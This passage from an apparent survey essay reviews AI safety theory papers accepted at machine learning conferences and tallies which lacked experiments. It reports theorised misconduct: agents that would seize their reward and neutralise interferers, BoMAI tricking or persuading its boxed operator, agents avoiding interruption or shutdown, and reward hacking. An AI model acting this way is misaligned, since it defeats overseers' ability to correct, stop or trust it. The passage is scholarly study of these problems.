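Suppose pushing a box into a corner saves the agent 2 points, but four of its ten auxiliary goals depend on being able to move the box. If losing the box lowers the agent's score by 20 points on each of those four, the average change across all ten is 8. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 4, which exceeds the 2 points saved, so the agent takes the longer route without having been told that boxes matter. The penalty also applies to increases in the auxiliary scores, which discourages the agent from gaining power over things unrelated to its task.

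In small gridworlds, a program can store every Qᵢ in a table. This is impossible in SafeLife, where even a 25 × 25 board whose cells are only alive or dead has about 10¹⁸⁸ configurations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (NeurIPS 2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used neural networks instead of tables. They found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still completing its task.

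Both versions are runnable, so comparing them tests the effect of the experiments' scale, not of computability. This is still the strongest case for the acceptance hypothesis, because the idea and two of the three authors stayed the same, and the referees praised the experiments while finding little value in the theory. But there is no sign that a machine learning conference had rejected the gridworld version, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* was accepted at NeurIPS in the same year with gridworld experiments alone.

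## Which papers were accepted without experiments or without a runnable algorithm?

Researchers working on side effects persuaded NeurIPS referees with experiments. Other safety theorists had papers accepted at similar conferences without experiments, and some of them wrote about agents that no computer can run. A paper is a clear exception to the acceptance hypothesis only if it passed review for a conference's main programme with neither an experiment nor a usable algorithm. A paper that lacks only the experiment is a weaker exception.

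### Universal agents at COLT and UAI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, asked how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language that defines its prior. In pure prediction, changing the language shifts the bound on the number of mistakes by only a constant. They found no such guarantee for AIXI and describe their results as "entirely negative".

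For any rule that a program can follow, such as "always go left", Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives most of its weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent disobeys. If this world has a weight of 10/11, the ordinary universal prior has the other 1/11, and values run from 0 to 1, then disobeying is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Obeying is worth whatever the ordinary prior predicts, say 0.3, so AIXI obeys. An obedient agent sees the same things in both worlds, so its experience never changes the weights.

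COLT accepted "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" in 2015 with theorems and no experiments. The paper proves that if AIXI has a fixed lifespan, then for any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. This undermines the usual claims that AIXI is optimal. One such claim is that AIXI gets the top score on a measure of intelligence proposed by Hutter and Shane Legg, but that score also depends on the programming language used to define the prior.

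A year later, UAI accepted *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike, Hutter and two others. It proves that an agent using Thompson sampling approaches the best possible value on average in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step also goes to zero. Without that condition, one early mistake might permanently prevent it from getting most of the reward.

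### The grain of truth theorem

UAI also accepted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) that year. The problem is to find a set of strategies that includes the best response to uncertainty about which of those strategies the other players are using. The paper begins with a small set that works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every player plans to cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and to defect forever after that. A player who believes this about the opponent should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to stop, then defect first. That plan is also in the set, so the set contains its own best responses. Once the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

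Their general solution is the set of all strategies that a randomised program can follow with the help of a reflective oracle. The proof that this set includes the best responses has three steps:

1. A program with the oracle can represent the player's overall beliefs, which are a weighted average of all the environments in the class. The average therefore belongs to the class too.
2. Such a program can calculate the value V of each action to any precision by planning far enough ahead, because discounting limits how much later rewards can matter.
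3. To choose between actions A and B, the player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + (V(A) − V(B))/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½.

If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the player chooses A. If both are worth the same, the probability is exactly ½, so the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. The player never has to confirm that two values are equal, whereas the need to do so is one reason AIXI is so hard to compute.

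Players who don't know what game they are in may not reach an equilibrium, even with the right set of strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though either could win every round by changing strategy. Leike and colleagues show that the "always go left" priors described above can keep both players in these habits forever. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and the main theorem is that they converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game.

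UAI accepted the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues, which has no experiment and leaves the proofs about several players to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. They call their solution "purely theoretical", although the strategies are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original problem, which was about Bayesian players in a known game that repeats forever. Their longer version gives one.

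### The unambitious agent

AAAI focuses less on theory than COLT or UAI, so its acceptance of an impractical agent is more surprising. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a capable enough reward maximiser would take control of its own reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, they describe an agent that eventually has no reason to do so. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* page lists the paper at AAAI 2020.

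The agent, called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get zero reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final, so power outside the room can't increase those rewards.

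This argument is incomplete because BoMAI must learn how its world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, not what the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all of BoMAI's experience, so its prior has to favour the harmless one.

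Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise memory. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A program that uses ℓ cells during the episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, needing 20 extra cells cuts a program's starting weight by a factor of about a million. A harmless model can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards, while a dangerous one has to track outside events before it can output the reward.

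BoMAI's safety theorem is that the probability of BoMAI returning to dangerous models forever approaches zero as β does. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. A smaller β also makes BoMAI take longer to accept an accurate model that needs a lot of memory.

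BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn. This probability goes to zero because BoMAI starts with only a finite amount of uncertainty to remove. A second theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin. But reward depends on convincing the operator, so BoMAI may give a persuasive wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, since the agent has no wider goals.

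Both theorems hold only in the limit, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. They call BoMAI "wildly intractable" and compare it to the exhaustive search that came before practical chess programs, a comparison Yudkowsky also uses to defend unbounded analysis. BoMAI as defined is probably not even computable, because one rule sets all later rewards to zero if a world-model never reads another action, and no program can determine in every case whether that will happen. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and still describes the agent as "not practical".

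### Pessimism and self-prediction

In 2020, COLT accepted a related paper, Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps a set of its most probable world-models and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best, much like the planner in inverse reward design. It can also ask a mentor to act. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even one its designers didn't think of.

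The reasoning resembles that behind the "always go left" prior. Some of the agent's models imply that an unprecedented event would bring zero reward forever, and nothing can refute them until the event happens. In *Bad Universal Priors*, such models keep AIXI in an arbitrary habit, whereas here the resulting caution protects people, and the mentor lets the agent keep learning.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues), accepted at NeurIPS in 2023, introduces Self-AIXI, an uncomputable agent that predicts its own later actions instead of searching every possible future. It then picks the action that looks best one step ahead. The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's.

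Wyeth later objected that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) agrees and suggests a repair in which the agent occasionally acts at random, which is enough to prove that its behaviour is nearly optimal in the long run. Self-AIXI's beliefs about its own policy must also allow for the policy it actually follows, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that a reflective oracle makes such beliefs easy to find. The mistaken theorem about Adam did little harm because people could see that Adam worked, but nobody can run Self-AIXI to check whether it works.

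### Computable theory without experiments

The main results of the next three papers involve nothing uncomputable, and a student could have tested them in an afternoon. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), also at UAI, studies whether an agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions.

Suppose a robot can earn 7 points indoors or 10 outdoors, but half the time it goes outside, its operators bring it back before it earns anything. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, so its estimate stays at 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, including forced returns, so its estimate falls to 5 and it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns what would be best without interruptions, as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to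 explore, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. They extend the result to an uncomputable agent. Their paper has no experiments, but in a later test in the DeepMind gridworlds, Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, didn't disable its interruptions.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) appeared at NeurIPS. Its theorem is easiest to see in a small MDP. From the start, the agent can go left to state A or right to a junction that leads to B or C, and it stays forever in whichever of these three states it reaches. The agent discounts future reward very little, so its optimal policy is to go to the state with the highest reward.

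Any three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of these, so going left is optimal in two cases and going right in four. If A is being switched off and the junction leads to nine other outcomes instead of two, staying on is optimal in 90 percent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by roughly the average value an optimal agent could get from it across many reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of ½ and the junction ⅔.

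The general theorem uses the same swapping of rewards. If one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more, the first is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. This explains why agents with very different goals might all avoid being switched off, but the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If A were split into three versions of being switched off, going left would be optimal more often than going right.

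Turner later doubted that we can learn much about trained systems from the theorem. It describes policies that are exactly optimal for a reward function, which training doesn't generally find. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argued that reward strengthens some of a network's tendencies and weakens others, so the trained network needn't pursue reward. If so, the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on is a poor guide to how often training would produce a network that resists shutdown.

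*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), another NeurIPS paper, calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 true point for cleaning the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom, but the proxy counts only the kitchen. If the robot can only choose to always or never clean each room, the proxy is unhackable. To raise the proxy reward, the robot must start cleaning the kitchen. At worst, it also stops cleaning the bathroom, which leaves the true reward unchanged.

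If the robot switches from cleaning each room half the time to cleaning the kitchen 60 percent of the time and the bathroom 20 percent, the proxy rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem therefore rules out any useful simplification of the true reward that ranks policies differently, and the paper presents it without a trained agent.

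### Logical induction and the recent preprints

"Logical Induction", the best-known result about ideal reasoning, never appeared in the main programme of a machine learning conference. When someone asked in 2016 whether it would be published, a MIRI staff member replied that it was going to journals. He added that MIRI planned to publish more in venues like UAI, but didn't want to recreate academia's pressure to publish.

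About two years later, a philosopher of science complained that no peer-reviewed journal had published "Logical Induction", even though Open Philanthropy had based its 2017 grant to MIRI largely on that paper. The critic also found no 2017 conference papers on MIRI's list, but overlooked the paper's short version, which appeared at TARK that year. It was refereed, though not by machine learning specialists.

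MIRI's *Revisions* page records four versions of the full paper between September 2016 and December 2017, and edits to an abridged version as late as November 2020. The page lists a journal or conference for several other papers, but not for the full or abridged version of this one. There is no public sign that anyone submitted the work to a machine learning conference, so the lack of a listed venue isn't evidence that one rejected it. At more than a hundred pages, the full paper was also far over the eight-page limit at NIPS.

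Recent papers on universal agents have mostly been outside the main programmes too. As of February 2026, the *Cole Wyeth* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed the longer grain of truth paper and "Formalizing Embeddedness Failures" only as preprints. In *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth calls the first a "journal version" that isn't in a journal yet "because peer review is slow". In a post about the second, Wyeth mentions a presentation at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* appeared at the AGI conference in 2025.

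One 2025 paper from the same circle was published at UAI, according to dblp's *Marcus Hutter* page. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that keeping an agent close to a model of trusted behaviour may not keep it safe. It uses the same mathematics as AIXI but also includes an experiment with a language model. This supports the acceptance hypothesis only weakly, since the other papers may never have been submitted to a comparable conference.

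### The accepted papers side by side

The table lists the exceptions above and prominent main-track papers from the lines of work covered earlier. "Computability" refers to the main object each paper studies.

| Paper | Venue | Computability | Algorithm | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and Hutter, computability of AIXI | UAI 2015 | Uncomputable | Only in the limit | No |
| Leike and Hutter, universal priors | COLT 2015 | Uncomputable | No | No |
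| Leike and colleagues, grain of truth | UAI 2016 | Limit-computable | Only in the limit | No |
| *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* | UAI 2016 | Depends on the environments | Intractable in general | No |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI 2016 | Computable | Yes | No |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | IJCAI 2017 | Tractable | Formula | Plots only |
| *Occam's razor* | NIPS 2018 | Computable apart from its measure of simplicity | No | No |
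| Cohen and colleagues, BoMAI | AAAI 2020 | Probably uncomputable | Intractable | Not of the agent |
| *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* | COLT 2020 | Idealised | Intractable | No |
| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* | NeurIPS 2020 | Computable | Remedies in outline | No |
| *Agent Incentives* | AAAI 2021 | Tractable | Graph test | No |
| *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | NeurIPS 2021 | Computable | No | No |
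| *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | NeurIPS 2022 | Computable | No | No |
| *Self-Predictive Universal AI* | NeurIPS 2023 | Uncomputable | Not for the exact agent | Not of the exact agent |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | NIPS 2016 | Computable, exponential | Approximate | Yes |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | NIPS 2017 | Intractable | Approximate | Gridworld |
| *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | IJCAI 2017 | Approximates an uncomputable agent | Yes | Gridworld |
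| Malik and colleagues, faster assistance games | ICML 2018 | Computable | Yes | Yes |
| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | NeurIPS 2020 | Computable | Yes | Yes |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* | NeurIPS 2020 | Computable | Yes | Gridworld |
| *Path-Specific Objectives* | AAAI 2022 | Computable | Yes | Yes |
| *Robust agents learn causal world models* | ICLR 2024 | Computable | Yes | Simulated data |
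| *Learning Universal Predictors* | ICML 2024 | Approximates an uncomputable predictor | Yes | Yes |
| *AssistanceZero* | ICML 2025 | Approximate solution | Yes | Yes, including people |

Fourteen of these 24 papers have no experiment on the main object of study, but we can't infer referees' preferences from that proportion. Many of the fourteen are in the table because they are exceptions, and the other ten because they are well known. The table also omits rejected papers and those submitted directly to a workshop or specialist meeting. The rows aren't independent either. Hutter co-wrote six of the seven experiment-free papers on universal agents, and Leike, his former student, wrote the seventh with two colleagues.

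Five of the fourteen appeared at NeurIPS and none at ICML or ICLR. The other nine went to UAI, COLT, AAAI and IJCAI.
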